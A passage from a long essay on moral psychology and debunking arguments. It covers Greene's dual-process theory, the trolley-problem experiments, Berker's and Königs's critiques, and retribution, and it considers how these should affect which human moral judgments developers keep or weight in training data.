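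Even this may be an overestimate. Small studies that contradicted the theory seem to have gone unpublished, and Rehren's two corrections for this gave estimates slightly below zero. He found no significant effect when he looked only at the divisive personal dilemmas that Greene considers the best test. One of the larger experiments in the set, *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, compared 543 people who had to answer quickly with 559 who had to wait. The hurried group gave utilitarian answers 48.6% of the time and the other group 45.3%, a small difference in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts.

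A defender could reply that these methods often fail to change how people think. Rehren did find a small effect, of 0.11 standard deviations, among experiments that confirmed that the manipulation had worked. Studies that compare people with one another also support the theory more. Many have found that people with a more reflective style of thinking give more utilitarian answers, and Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020) support Greene's view in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*. But reflective people differ from others in many ways, including their education, so these findings don't show that reflection changed their judgments.

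Greene accepted in 2023 that the theory may have to drop the idea that one answer starts to form before the other. He still thinks that two processes compete, mainly because of the brain-damage studies. Quinlan and Cohen doubt that there are two processes. They note that researchers usually classify an answer as utilitarian or deontological and then assume that reasoning of the same kind produced it. If half of a group would pull the lever, half may have reasoned about outcomes and half about duties, but the split could also come from guessing or from a single process that makes mistakes.

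Their objection matters more for training data than the dispute over timing does, because a dataset usually records only the verdict. If the verdict doesn't reveal the process that produced it, a developer can't pick out the judgments that came from automatic emotion by selecting all the deontological labels.

### Stored values and computed values

"Heuristic" usually means a rule of thumb, which is too vague to tell us when one will fail. In 2013 two psychologists, Fiery Cushman in *Action, Outcome, and Value* and Molly Crockett in *Models of Morality*, made the idea more precise using reinforcement learning, the theory of how agents learn from reward and punishment. It describes two ways to evaluate an action. A model-free learner stores one value, Q(a), for each type of action a, and adjusts it after each experience:

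Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a))

Here r is the reward that followed the action and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the learner adjusts. A model-based learner works out a value at the moment of choice from what it expects to happen:

V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · U(s)

P(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to outcome s, and U(s) is how good that outcome is. A moral heuristic is a judgment that relies on a stored value for a type of action instead of a value computed from the action's outcomes.

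Suppose that every time a child shoves someone, the victim cries and an adult scolds the child, for a reward of −10. With α at 0.1, the stored value of shoving goes from 0 to −1, then to −1.9, and after 20 shoves it is about −8.8. Pulling levers has had no bad results, so its stored value is still 0, as is that of standing still.

Years later, as an adult, the child considers Footbridge. If U is minus the number of deaths, the computed value is −1 for pushing and −5 for doing nothing, which favours pushing. The stored values are −8.8 and 0, which favour doing nothing. In Switch the stored values are equal, so the choice depends on the computed values. The person therefore treats the two cases differently although the numbers of deaths are the same. The stored value of shoving comes from 20 occasions on which shoving did harm and never saved five lives.

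Cushman and three colleagues had already found signs of stored values in *Simulating Murder* (2012). Volunteers performed pretend attacks, such as hitting an experimenter's fake leg with a hammer. Their blood vessels narrowed, a sign of stress, even though they knew that nobody would be hurt. The narrowing was greater than when they watched someone else do the same thing or performed a similar harmless action. A stored value for hitting people would explain this reaction, but computing the outcome would not.

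This version of dual-process theory fits the evidence on timing better. Rescuing people usually brings thanks, so a person could also have a high stored value for rescuing and give the utilitarian answer at once. But then the theory no longer links heuristics to deontology in particular. It also doesn't explain how the mind sorts actions into types. Pushing the man is a shove, a killing and a rescue, and the stored value that comes to mind depends on which description the person uses.

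### Sunstein's moral heuristics

In *Moral Heuristics* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that people often take a moral rule that is right in most cases and apply it where its justification no longer holds. In one study of betrayal that he cites, people were asked to choose between two cars with different airbags. In a serious crash, a driver of the first car had a 2% chance of dying. A driver of the second had a 1% chance, plus a 0.01% chance of being killed by the airbag itself. Many people chose the first car, even though the risk of dying was almost twice as high. Sunstein suggests they were applying a rule against betrayal, which makes good sense when judging people but much less when choosing an airbag.

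He explains objections to pollution permits in a similar way. Letting someone pay to do wrong is usually bad, so a permit to pollute looks like a licence to do wrong, even if a market in permits would reduce pollution more cheaply than a fixed limit on each factory's emissions.

The airbag case is persuasive because the chooser's own survival is at stake and almost every moral theory implies that they should choose the safer car. Sunstein wanted examples like this, which don't depend on accepting utilitarianism. Moral theories disagree about Footbridge. A deontologist can say that the rule against killing applies correctly there, and calling the rule a heuristic doesn't refute that. Psychologists can check people's answers about probability against mathematics, but a critic of a moral heuristic needs an independent reason to think that it gives the wrong answer, and in the disputed cases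 that reason is usually another moral judgment.

### Greene's argument from unfamiliar problems

Greene tries to avoid this difficulty in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014) by judging intuitions on how they formed instead of on what they say. He compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are quick and good for the situations their designers had in mind, such as portraits and landscapes. For anything unusual, a photographer does better to adjust the camera by hand. In outline, he argues as follows:

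1. Automatic responses work well only where feedback has shaped them, through genes, culture or personal experience.
2. Some moral problems are unfamiliar, in the sense that none of these has supplied enough feedback about them.
3. It would take a "cognitive miracle" for automatic responses to handle such problems well.
4. So people facing unfamiliar problems should rely less on automatic responses and more on controlled reasoning.

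The conclusion is comparative, so it supports down-weighting intuitions better than discarding them. *Against Reflective Equilibrium?*, a set of lecture slides, develops a stronger version of the argument, in which intuitions about unfamiliar cases can't support moral knowledge at all. The slides use this claim to pose a dilemma for reflective equilibrium. If people start from intuitions about unfamiliar cases, their starting points are unjustified, but if they start only from familiar cases, they have no justification for extending the resulting principles to unfamiliar ones. A moral learner trained only on everyday examples would face the same generalization problem when asked about, say, editing the genes of embryos.

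Greene's argument is hard to reconcile with those of Street and Joyce, because he counts natural selection as a kind of experience that can make automatic responses trustworthy. All three can be right only if "trustworthy" means something other than tracking independent moral truths, such as helping people live together peacefully. A developer who uses Greene's argument together with Street's or Joyce's to justify removing data needs to say which standard of trustworthiness applies.

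There is also a gap between steps 3 and 4. That automatic responses do badly on unfamiliar problems doesn't show that controlled reasoning does better. Reasoning about outcomes needs some view of which outcomes are good, and people probably get that view from intuition too. The slides quote the philosopher Peter Railton's example that debilitating pain is a bad thing, other things being equal. If no one may rely on a claim like this without further argument, it is hard to see how a calculation could begin. Greene could answer that people have had plenty of feedback about pain, so this intuition is a familiar one. (Selim Berker, a philosopher, has a more general objection, that the psychological findings do no work in arguments like Greene's.)

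### Intuition as learned competence

Railton thinks Greene underrates automatic processes. In *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014), he argues that emotion is part of a flexible learning system that builds detailed expectations about people and situations. An experienced driver brakes before she can say what worried her, and a socially skilled person can sense that a remark would hurt. On this view, an intuition may draw on much more information than a person could state, so their inability to justify it is no sign that it is unreliable.

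He applies this to Footbridge. Someone who would throw a stranger off a bridge is probably someone to fear, and a person's discomfort may reflect what they have learned about such people. The intuition would then be a response to something real, but it would be evidence about the character of those who push, so a utilitarian could accept it and still think the push is right in this case.

Railton's examples involve quick and frequent feedback. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that skilled intuition requires a fairly regular environment and prolonged opportunity to learn its patterns. Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet these conditions, and some have recognized dangerous infections before blood tests detected them. People who try to predict political events years ahead do not meet them, however confident they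 feel.

People often get feedback on everyday moral choices. Someone who breaks a promise usually finds out how the other person feels about it. But a donor to a distant charity rarely finds out whether the money helped anyone, and a voter almost never learns what difference a single vote made. So Railton and Greene may disagree more about how far past learning extends to new cases than about how intuition works.

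The quality of the feedback matters as well as the amount. Suppose adults scold a child every time she plays with children of a lower caste. By the formula above, she will acquire a strongly negative stored value for doing so. She has plenty of consistent experience, and her intuition predicts very well how the adults around her will react, but it is still a bad guide to how she should treat other children. A moral intuition can therefore be well trained through familiarity and still be wrong, so a developer who gave familiar judgments more weight would also give more weight to long-established prejudices.

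### Simple rules under uncertainty

Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist who has spent much of his career defending heuristics, questions the assumption that calculation is better when people have time for it. In *Moral Satisficing* (2010) he distinguishes situations of risk, in which someone knows all the options, outcomes and probabilities, from situations of uncertainty, in which they don't. Under uncertainty, a simple rule that ignores information can do better than a complex method, because the complex method also fits random variation in past data.

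His favourite illustration is the simplest investment rule, which is to divide the money equally among the available assets. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared this rule with 14 more sophisticated methods in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), and none of them consistently did better on new data. For a portfolio of 25 assets, they estimated that the standard method would need about 250 years of data to outperform the equal split.

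The same reasoning can support a rule against pushing people off bridges. Let p be the probability that the man's body would stop the trolley. Pushing him leads to 1 + 5(1 − p) expected deaths, and doing nothing leads to 5, so pushing is better only if p is above 0.2. Philosophers stipulate that p is 1, but a bystander in a real emergency would have to guess, and a firm refusal to push protects against guessing too high. For example, a frightened person who guessed 0.5 when the truth was 0.1 might push the man, killing him and raising the expected number of deaths from 5 to 5.5.

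So a person who rejects the push may be following a rule that works well in real cases, even if it gives a poor answer in the imaginary one. Someone training a system for real decisions might want to keep the judgment for that reason. But this defence covers only rules whose results people can check. In finance, people can measure the later return. To check whether a moral rule does better than calculation, we first have to decide what counts as doing well.

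Gigerenzer doesn't claim that heuristics are always good. He discusses a German police battalion whose commander ordered it to massacre the Jews in a Polish village in 1942. The commander allowed any man who felt unable to take part to step forward, but only about a dozen of some 500 did so at first. Gigerenzer thinks many of the others followed a rule not to break ranks, which ordinarily helps a group cooperate. A developer can't tell from the rule alone whether a judgment based on it is good, because that depends on the situation in which the person applied it.

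### Measuring familiarity

To apply Greene's argument to a dataset, someone would have to score each case for familiarity, and there is no accepted way to do this. Footbridge is unfamiliar if we describe it as a case in which one body can stop a trolley, but very familiar if we describe it as shoving an unsuspecting stranger into danger. Which description we choose depends on which features we think matter, and people who disagree about Footbridge disagree about which features matter.

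Greene suggests that problems created by new technology are likely to be unfamiliar, and in *Moral Tribes* (2013) he recommends switching to controlled reasoning when groups with different moral outlooks disagree. Disagreement is easy to measure in a dataset with several raters per case, but it is a poor guide to whether people have experience with a problem. People have always faced unwanted pregnancies, and they still disagree about abortion. Conversely, nearly everyone in a society may agree about a new practice because nobody has thought about it much.

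A developer might instead count how often similar cases appear in a model's training text. But this would measure how often people write about a problem, which can be very different from how often they face it. Philosophers and psychologists have described trolley cases thousands of times, for example, but hardly anyone has faced such a choice.

Asking which raters have had feedback on which kinds of case would be more informative. A nurse who has cared for many dying patients has seen the effects of continuing and of stopping treatment, unlike most members of the public. A developer could record such experience for each rater and each kind of case, and weight their judgments accordingly. But the nurse would have learned more about how patients and families respond than about whether hastening a death is ever permissible.

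### Response time and deliberation as labels

Survey software records response times automatically, but using them to down-weight quick answers as heuristic would first discount some of the least controversial judgments in the dataset. Koenigs and colleagues found that their comparison groups agreed almost completely that the act was wrong in eight of the personal dilemmas, including one in which a parent abandons a baby for convenience. The healthy participants answered these eight faster than the divisive ones because the cases were easy.

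Greene and his co-authors noted in 2001 that people may take longer to give an unusual answer whatever its content, and they added dilemmas to control for this. The effect would bias a dataset that gave slow answers more weight. Suppose that 90 people reject the push in Footbridge, 60 of them quickly, and that 10 approve, two of them quickly. If each quick answer counts a quarter as much as a slow one, the weighted share who reject the push falls from 90% to about 84%. If the minority is slow only because it is a minority, the same weighting would favour minority answers to every other question, including cruel ones.

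A developer could avoid comparing different people by asking everyone twice, as Bago and De Neys did. Their figures imply that about 79% of first answers were utilitarian, against 85% of considered ones, so collecting only considered answers would have shifted the label about six percentage points toward the utilitarian answer. That would be an improvement only if the considered answers are better, which their timing can't show. De Neys (2020), in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, warns against assuming that deliberate thinking is correct by definition. People can use extra time to notice that they misread the case or to find excuses for what they already wanted to believe.

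Very short response times are still useful, because someone who answers before they could have read the question has not made a moral judgment. A developer could also compare the reliability of fast and slow answers on cases whose answers are not seriously disputed. But even if slow answers were right more often on those cases, the developer would have to assume that the same is true of disputed cases like Footbridge, where nobody can check it.

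## Intuitions that respond to morally irrelevant features

Researchers use response times and brain scans to try to find out how people reach their moral judgments. A simpler kind of debunking argument doesn't require knowing this. Suppose raters condemn a nurse for hiding a diagnosis in a story set on a Monday, but excuse her when the same story is set on a Tuesday. The day is morally irrelevant, so one of the two judgments is wrong, even if nobody can explain why the raters answered as they did.

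The argument has two premises:

1. People's judgment of a case changes with a certain feature when everything else stays the same.
2. That feature is morally irrelevant, meaning that it should make no difference to the verdict.
3. So people's judgments of such cases are at least partly unreliable.

In these arguments, unlike the evolutionary ones, the belief changes while the truth stays the same. Experimenters can test the first premise, that an intuition responds to a certain feature, by changing only that feature and counting the answers. But the second premise, that the feature is morally irrelevant, is a moral claim, and most of the dispute is about how much the argument depends on it.

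### Pushing a man or dropping him through a trapdoor

The best-known evidence comes from variations on Footbridge. Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, approached people in public places in New York and Boston and gave each of them one version to judge. In every version, a bystander can save five workmen by making another workman fall in front of the trolley. Greene (2010), in *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, a work in progress, gives the share of each group that approved:

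| What the bystander does | Touches the man | Uses his own strength on him | People asked | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes him with his hands | yes | yes | 154 | 31% |
| Pushes him with a pole | no | yes | 72 | 33% |
| Opens a trapdoor with a switch beside him | no | no | 160 | 59% |
| Opens a trapdoor with a distant switch | no | no | 82 | 63% |

Personal force affected people's judgments, but touching the man or standing near him made no significant difference. Greene and colleagues define personal force as force that comes from the agent's muscles and acts directly on the victim. Replacing the pole with a nearby switch removed personal force and almost doubled approval. The same change raised ratings by 0.40 standard deviations on a nine-point scale of acceptability.

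The effect also appears without trolleys. In a smaller experiment, 91 people judged a case in which a speedboat can save five drowning swimmers only if a passenger who can't swim goes overboard first. On a scale from 1 ("forbidden") to 7 ("obligatory"), pushing the passenger out by hand averaged 2.28 and pushing him with an oar averaged 2.33. Accelerating so that he fell off the back averaged 3.3.

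People might object to pushing because they doubt that it would work. The researchers therefore asked the trolley participants how likely the plan was to succeed in real life, and adjusted for their answers. Those who expected a worse result approved less, but according to Greene, the adjustment shrank the difference between Switch and Footbridge by only about 10%.

Force seems to matter only when the harm is intended. In another experiment, the bystander must cross a narrow footbridge to reach a switch, and a man is in the way. People were more willing to accept running across and knocking the man off by accident than pushing him aside on purpose, though he dies either way. Many deontologists accept the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. Force therefore seems to strengthen people's response to whether harm is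 intended, which many philosophers consider morally relevant. Bago and colleagues repeated these experiments in 45 countries and found the same pattern in the United States and other Western countries.

Cushman and Greene (2011) report that people who recognize the influence of force in their own moral judgments often reject it as irrelevant. One participant admitted being "fooled" because pulling a line seemed more passive.

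### Order and wording

The order in which someone reads two cases is even more clearly irrelevant. When experiments showed that order affects people's moral judgments, some philosophers replied that the participants were untrained and that experts would do better. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, notes that this "expertise defense" was easy to test. According to Tobia and colleagues, the defense requires that philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and be less susceptible to irrelevant factors.

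The results so far are discouraging. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave moral scenarios in varying order to professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics. The scenarios concerned double effect, the difference between acting and failing to act, and moral luck (whether people deserve more blame when chance makes the results of their actions worse). The order affected all three groups' judgments to a similar degree.

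Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, tested whether philosophers do better when they slow down. The participants were hundreds of people with graduate degrees in philosophy and a comparison group with graduate degrees in other fields. Some read Switch before a case of pushing or dropping a man, and others read the cases in the opposite order.

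They also answered versions of a problem devised by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which a disease threatens 600 people. One wording says that a programme will save 200 of them, and the other says that 400 will die. The outcome is the same, but people tend to choose the programme under the first wording and gamble on saving everyone under the second. The philosophers were no less sensitive to order or wording than the comparison group. Making people wait and encouraging them to consider other versions and descriptions of the case did not reduce either effect.

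A developer therefore can't remove these effects just by hiring philosophers as raters. Raters usually judge many cases in a row, so order matters in practice too. Shuffling the cases for each rater prevents any one order from dominating the dataset. But a rater's answer about Switch may still depend on whether the other cases are about shoving people or breaking promises.

### How many judgments stay the same

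A feature can affect the average answer while leaving most people's answers alone. Each participant in the trapdoor experiment saw only one version, so nobody knows exactly who would have changed their mind. But the approval rates set limits. If a share a approves of pushing and a share b approves of the trapdoor, the share who would give the same answer to both lies between

|a + b − 1| and 1 − |a − b|

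If 31% of people approve of the push and 59% approve of the trapdoor, then between 10% and 72% would judge both cases the same way. The lower figure is hard to believe, because it would require everyone who approves of the push to object to the trapdoor. If force only makes people less willing to approve, the share is exactly 72%.

On that assumption, 28% of people reject the push only because it involves force. They are about two in five of the 69% who reject it, and the rest would also reject the trapdoor. A developer who discarded every rejection of the push because force influences such judgments would mostly discard answers that don't depend on force.

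According to a note in *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment*, Joanna Demaree-Cotton argued in 2016 that philosophers had overstated how much findings about the presentation of information undermine moral judgment. The trapdoor figures show how a study can find a striking effect even though most answers stay the same. However, a stable answer can still be wrong, as when someone condemns interracial marriage however the question is worded.

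A dataset that stores only the majority verdict would label pushing the man "wrong" and dropping him "not wrong", even though only 28% of the answers changed. Storing the approval rate instead would show that people were divided in both cases.

### Berker's objection

In *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, Berker (2009) criticizes how Greene and Peter Singer use such findings. He thinks their best argument is that deontological intuitions, unlike utilitarian ones, carry no weight because they come from an emotional process that responds to a morally irrelevant feature, namely whether a dilemma is personal.

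His main objection is that the argument doesn't need the neuroscience. It would be just as strong if we deleted the word "emotional", or if both kinds of intuition came from the same part of the brain. The argument depends on which features people respond to and whether those features are relevant, and the claim that a feature is irrelevant is itself a moral intuition. So the argument leads back to the old dispute between utilitarians and deontologists about which features are relevant.

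Berker also doubts that "personal" describes what deontological intuitions respond to. He borrows a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm, in which five people sit on a giant turntable in the path of a trolley. Someone can push the turntable to swing them clear, but it will crush a bystander. Kamm thinks this is permissible, which is a typically utilitarian judgment. Yet the case is personal under Greene's 2001 definition, because pushing the turntable creates a new threat that seriously harms a particular person. Greene has since agreed that the definition fails.

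Whether a feature seems morally irrelevant depends partly on how we describe it. A killer's physical closeness to the victim sounds irrelevant, but the difference between creating a new threat to someone and redirecting an existing one sounds much less so, and that difference was part of the definition Greene's team actually used. Berker expects that once we know exactly what deontological intuitions respond to, we may well decide that it matters morally.

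A deontologist can similarly object that utilitarian intuitions may fail to respond to relevant features, such as the fact that the person who dies gets nothing in return for the benefit to the five.

### Greene's reply

Greene accepts that his argument needs a moral premise that science can't supply, but he maintains that science still contributes to the argument. He compares his case with research suggesting that a defendant's race affects jury decisions in death-penalty cases. If jurors ought to ignore race, some of these decisions are unfair. No experiment could show that jurors ought to ignore race, but we need the research to conclude that juries have failed to do so.

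He thinks the trapdoor experiment serves the same purpose. It shows that personal force influences people's judgments, and nearly everyone, including deontologists, agrees that personal force is morally irrelevant. His premise therefore doesn't assume that utilitarianism is true.

This answers a good part of the objection. Berker says no reasonable philosopher would think it matters whether someone kills with their bare hands or from a distance. He doubts only that anything so crude explains deontological judgments, and the experiment suggests that it explains some of them. Greene and Berker also disagree less about neuroscience than they seem to. Greene says brain data are useful because they support his dual-process theory, though other evidence could support it too. Berker allows that brain data might help identify which features to test. For a developer, then, rewriting a case and collecting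 new answers is more useful than knowing which brain areas were active.

One remaining difficulty is that nobody is sure what the experiment varied. Berker asks whether people would object just as strongly to forcing the man off the bridge at knifepoint, or to tricking him into stepping backwards. If they would, they may be responding to how the bystander overpowers or manipulates him, which is less obviously irrelevant than the use of muscle. Greene and colleagues acknowledge that their idea of personal force may need revision, and mention interaction between agent and victim as a possible alternative. Greene replies that the pole and nearby switch cases are so similar that any other difference between them won't be morally relevant either. That is plausible, but he is predicting that a feature nobody has identified will be morally irrelevant.

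The more serious difficulty, and the part of Berker's objection that still holds, is that an inconsistency doesn't show which verdict is wrong. Greene argues that people who only count deaths would treat the push and the trapdoor alike, so the error must lie in the intuitive response to pushing. But a deontologist could say that both acts are wrong because both use the man's body to stop a trolley, and that this is harder to see when the act is flipping a switch. On this view, the 59% who approved of the trapdoor were mistaken. The experiment is compatible with either reading, and choosing between them requires another moral judgment.

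A developer convinced only that force is irrelevant could treat the push and the nearby trapdoor as the same case. Weighting the two groups equally gives both cases an approval rate of 45%. This removes the difference due to force, and the developer doesn't have to decide whether force made people too strict about pushing or too lenient about the trapdoor.

### The trolley problem as a paradox

The philosopher Peter Königs draws a broader conclusion. He treats the trolley problem as a paradox, in which several claims all seem true but can't all be true together. In shortened form, they are:

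1. Killing one person to save five is permissible in Switch.
2. Killing one person to save five is impermissible in Footbridge.
3. There is no morally relevant difference between the two cases.
4. If there is no morally relevant difference between two cases, the same verdict applies to both.

Most philosophers who work on the problem try to reject claim 3 by finding a principle that separates the cases, such as the doctrine of double effect. Königs calls this an optimistic solution, because it would show that our intuitions respond to something important. A successful principle must fit people's intuitions and be plausible in its own right. If our intuitions about trolleys turned out to depend on the victims' hair colour, we would stop trusting them rather than conclude that hair colour matters. Even Kamm, who relies heavily on case intuitions, accepts this requirement.

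Königs favours a pessimistic solution: keep claims 3 and 4 and stop trusting the intuitions behind claims 1 and 2. Philosophers have searched for a suitable principle for decades, and each proposal has met counterexamples. The trapdoor result makes finding one even less likely, since a principle that fitted people's intuitions would have to condemn pushing the man but allow dropping him. The philosopher Shelly Kagan suspects that any principle that matched all our trolley intuitions would be full of distinctions that strike us as irrelevant. Königs thinks this is enough reason to distrust the intuitions, even without knowing exactly what they respond to.

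The long search is weaker evidence than he suggests. He compares it to the Gettier problem, the difficulty of saying exactly what knowledge is. But most philosophers still trust ordinary judgments about who knows what, and people can recognize an ungrammatical sentence without being able to state the rule it breaks. A principle may be unknown because it is complicated. The trapdoor comparison is better evidence because it involves two nearly identical acts whose difference looks trivial.

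The pessimistic solution would affect a dataset differently from Greene's argument. Greene distrusts intuitions against pushing but not those in favor of pulling the lever. Königs's argument applies to intuitions about both cases, so it would lead a developer to discount whole cases, not just the answers on one side.

### Driverless cars and the Moral Machine

Königs applies this lesson to driverless cars. If our intuitions about sacrificing one person for several mislead us in trolley cases, they probably also mislead us about very similar choices involving a car. He thinks people who work on the ethics of driverless cars should ignore their intuitions about crash cases, or at least discount them heavily, though he doesn't think moral intuitions are unreliable in general. The Moral Machine collected millions of these intuitions about crashes, so he doubts that we can learn much from its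 results about how cars should behave.

He would rely on more general judgments instead. For example, killing a few people is less bad than killing many, and a human life is worth more than an animal's. Killing someone who has broken traffic rules seems more acceptable than killing someone who hasn't. People in cars should not shift their risks onto cyclists and pedestrians, who chose a less dangerous way to travel. Killing a person sitting at a pavement café also seems worse than killing someone who chose to take part in traffic.

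Some of these judgments match preferences in the Moral Machine data, including those for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer and the law-abiding over law-breakers. A developer who followed Königs would keep those preferences, but on different grounds. The developer would have no grounds left for preferring people of high status or healthy weight. Königs leaves age open because ethicists disagree about whether it matters.

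However, general judgments rarely settle how much each consideration counts. Suppose a car must hit either one pedestrian who is crossing legally or two who are crossing against a red light. One of Königs's principles favours sparing the two and another favours sparing the one. Researchers could at least use the Moral Machine data to estimate how people trade numbers against lawfulness. Königs admits that applying his principles takes skill and judgment, but in a hard case like this, that judgment may be difficult to distinguish from an intuition about the case.

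### Whether simplified cases are to blame

Königs considers the objection that trolley intuitions are unreliable because trolley cases are artificial. The cases leave out most of what matters in real life, and people might judge better with a fuller description. If so, the unreliability would come from how philosophers design the cases and would not extend to intuitions about realistic crashes.

He replies that nobody has confirmed this explanation, and that real crashes also add risk, uncertainty and the need to predict what other drivers will do, all of which people handle badly. The Moral Machine also used highly simplified cases itself. This last point is reason enough to discount the Moral Machine's answers if simplification is the problem, but it wouldn't justify discounting the judgments of, say, crash investigators who had studied full reports.

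A stronger doubt seems to be that the best evidence against trolley intuitions concerns personal force, which is absent from the Moral Machine's driverless-car dilemmas. The speedboat case suggests that personal force distorts judgments about other subjects too, but the trapdoor versions suggest that its influence disappears when a mechanism does the killing.

Even with force removed, other irrelevant features may still affect those answers, as order and wording affect philosophers' judgments. Researchers can check for this by presenting the same crash in different words or after different cases. If the answers barely changed, Königs's analogy with trolleys would be a poor reason to discard them.

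### Whether general judgments are condensed case judgments

A developer who replaces case intuitions with general judgments assumes that the general judgments have some other source, but they may not. People might believe that hair colour is morally irrelevant only because they have considered many situations involving people with different hair and never found that it mattered. The general judgment would then be a summary of case intuitions and would have the same faults.

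Königs thinks his proposal holds up even if this is true. Trolley and crash cases would make up a tiny fraction of the cases behind any general judgment, and he has given no reason to distrust the rest. He adds that our general judgments about trolleys conflict with our intuitions about particular trolley cases, so the judgments can't simply be summaries of those intuitions.

His reply works best for judgments with broad support, such as that more deaths are worse than fewer, and is weaker for disputed principles. In their 2012 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked philosophers whether they endorsed general principles related to the scenarios. The order in which the philosophers had just read the scenarios substantially influenced their answers. So at least some general judgments of trained philosophers depend on which cases they recently considered, and in what order. For this reason,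 the lecture slides *Against Reflective Equilibrium?* extend their argument from judgments about particular scenarios to "debatable principles".

The same problem affects claims that a feature is morally irrelevant, since these are general judgments too. The claim that muscular force doesn't matter seems secure because people who disagree about Footbridge accept it, and because participants often endorse it after noticing that force had influenced them. There is no such agreement that it doesn't matter whether a death is a means or a side effect. Discarding labels because they reflect that difference would therefore rely on a premise at least as doubtful as the labels.

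The objection is true by construction for a moral learner trained only on labelled cases, because those cases are its only source of general judgments. If a developer removed every trolley and crash case from the training data, the learner would have to learn how to weigh one life against several from the remaining cases. Königs would see no particular reason to distrust those, but they would help only if they contained enough conflicts between people's interests to learn from.

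## Which classes of judgment survive debunking

Discarding every trolley case would remove a small and unusual part of most moral datasets. Some debunking arguments target much larger classes of judgment, such as judgments about punishment or judgments that rank humans above animals. But it is harder to find one bad influence that explains all the judgments in a larger class.

### A dilemma for broad debunking arguments

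Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, argue that anyone who wants to debunk a broad class of moral beliefs faces a dilemma. The debunker must show that some process is a main basis for the beliefs (the causal premise) and that it is a bad guide to right and wrong (the epistemic premise). But processes that strongly influence a large and varied class of beliefs usually aren't clearly bad guides, and those that are clearly bad usually have a small effect or affect few beliefs. May makes the same argument in *Defending Moral Judgment*, a chapter of his 2018 book *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind*.

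The order and wording of cases clearly shouldn't influence moral judgments, but their effects are usually small. Kumar and May cite Demaree-Cotton's estimate that about 80% of the judgments open to these effects stay the same, even excluding studies that found no effect.

Natural selection probably has a strong influence on moral judgment, but not clearly a bad one. Kumar and May compare it to a parent who punishes her child whenever he makes her angry. If lying, stealing and hitting make her angry, the child learns that these things are wrong, even though her anger may seem to have nothing to do with morality. Selection may likewise have worked by making people care about fairness and harm, which most moral theories count as relevant.

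The dilemma matters for training data because a debunking argument is about the process that produced a judgment, but developers select labels by subject or verdict. Discarding a class makes sense only if an unreliable process produced most of its labels. The judgments in an easily identified class, such as all those about punishment, usually have many causes, and a process that is unreliable for some of them may be reliable for others.

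Kumar and May think debunkers do better to target pairs of judgments. In a study of parole hearings that they cite, judges granted about 65% of applications just after a meal and almost none just before one. A judge's hunger is irrelevant, so if it explains the difference, some of these decisions were wrong, but we can't tell from the study which ones. (Critics have pointed out that prisoners without lawyers tended to come up last before a break, so hunger may not be the cause.) This kind of argument supports giving similar cases the same label, but not discarding either judgment.

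Zheng (2019), in *Rationalization, controversy, and the entanglement of moral-social cognition*, is more pessimistic, arguing that people can't separate moral thinking from social thinking, which tends to rationalize deep inequality. If she is right, living in an unjust society could have a strong, bad influence on a fairly broad class of moral judgments, such as those about what poor people deserve. A developer would still have to find out which of these judgments that influence had distorted.

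### Retribution

Retributivists hold that punishing wrongdoers is good or right in itself, because they deserve it. Wiegman (2017), in *The Evolution of Retribution*, tries to debunk the intuitions that support this view. He attributes them to anger, which he thinks makes people react to what someone has done without working out what punishment would achieve.

His main evidence is an experiment that Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2002. Four anonymous players each received 20 units of money and could invest some of it in a shared project. Each unit invested paid 0.4 units to every player, so the group received 1.6 units, but the investor lost 0.6. If three players invested everything and one invested nothing, the free rider ended with 44 units and the others with 24. By the sixth round, 58.9% of players invested nothing.

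In another version, players could pay one unit to take three from someone else. By the sixth round, 38.9% invested everything. More than 80% of players punished someone at least once, although they knew they would never meet the same person again. They punished as often in the last round, when no later group could benefit, as in earlier rounds. Players told Fehr and Gächter that if they met a free rider, they would feel angrier the further that person's investment fell below the others'.

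Wiegman suggests selection favoured this kind of anger because it deterred free riders. If so, people would feel that punishment is worthwhile in itself whether or not it is. Any value punishment has in itself is by definition separate from its value as a deterrent, so the feeling would be accurate only by coincidence.

He illustrates this with a version of Pinocchio. Geppetto builds Pinocchio as a scrawny cyborg boy and expects bullies to pick on him. Bullies learn to avoid boys who fight back, so Geppetto gives him a strong urge to do so even when he will lose. Pinocchio comes to believe that resisting bullies is good in itself. When he learns why he has the urge, he loses his reason for this belief, though he may still be wise to act on the urge.

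Wiegman thinks the argument doesn't apply to beliefs such as "pain is bad", because those beliefs aren't about an action having value apart from its results. Wiegman later extends the argument from the claim that punishment is good in itself to the claim that it is right in itself.

The evidence for the causal premise is thin. Wiegman himself says the experiment offers only "a pinch of evidence". It shows how retributive anger could have been useful to our ancestors, but not that selection favoured it for this reason. Losing a few units of money to a stranger is also very different from the crimes people usually have in mind when they say someone deserves to suffer.

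A retributivist can also challenge the epistemic premise. Wiegman finds it hard to see what could both trigger retributive intuitions and give punishment value in itself, but the wrongdoing is an obvious candidate. It makes people angry, and if retributivism is true, it also makes the punishment deserved. Players punished free riders more heavily the less those free riders had invested, as we would expect if players were responding to what each one deserved. This reply assumes that wrongdoers deserve punishment, much as Enoch's reply to Street assumes that survival is good. I don't think it gives anyone a new reason to believe in desert, but it shows that someone who already believes in it needn't regard anger as off-track.

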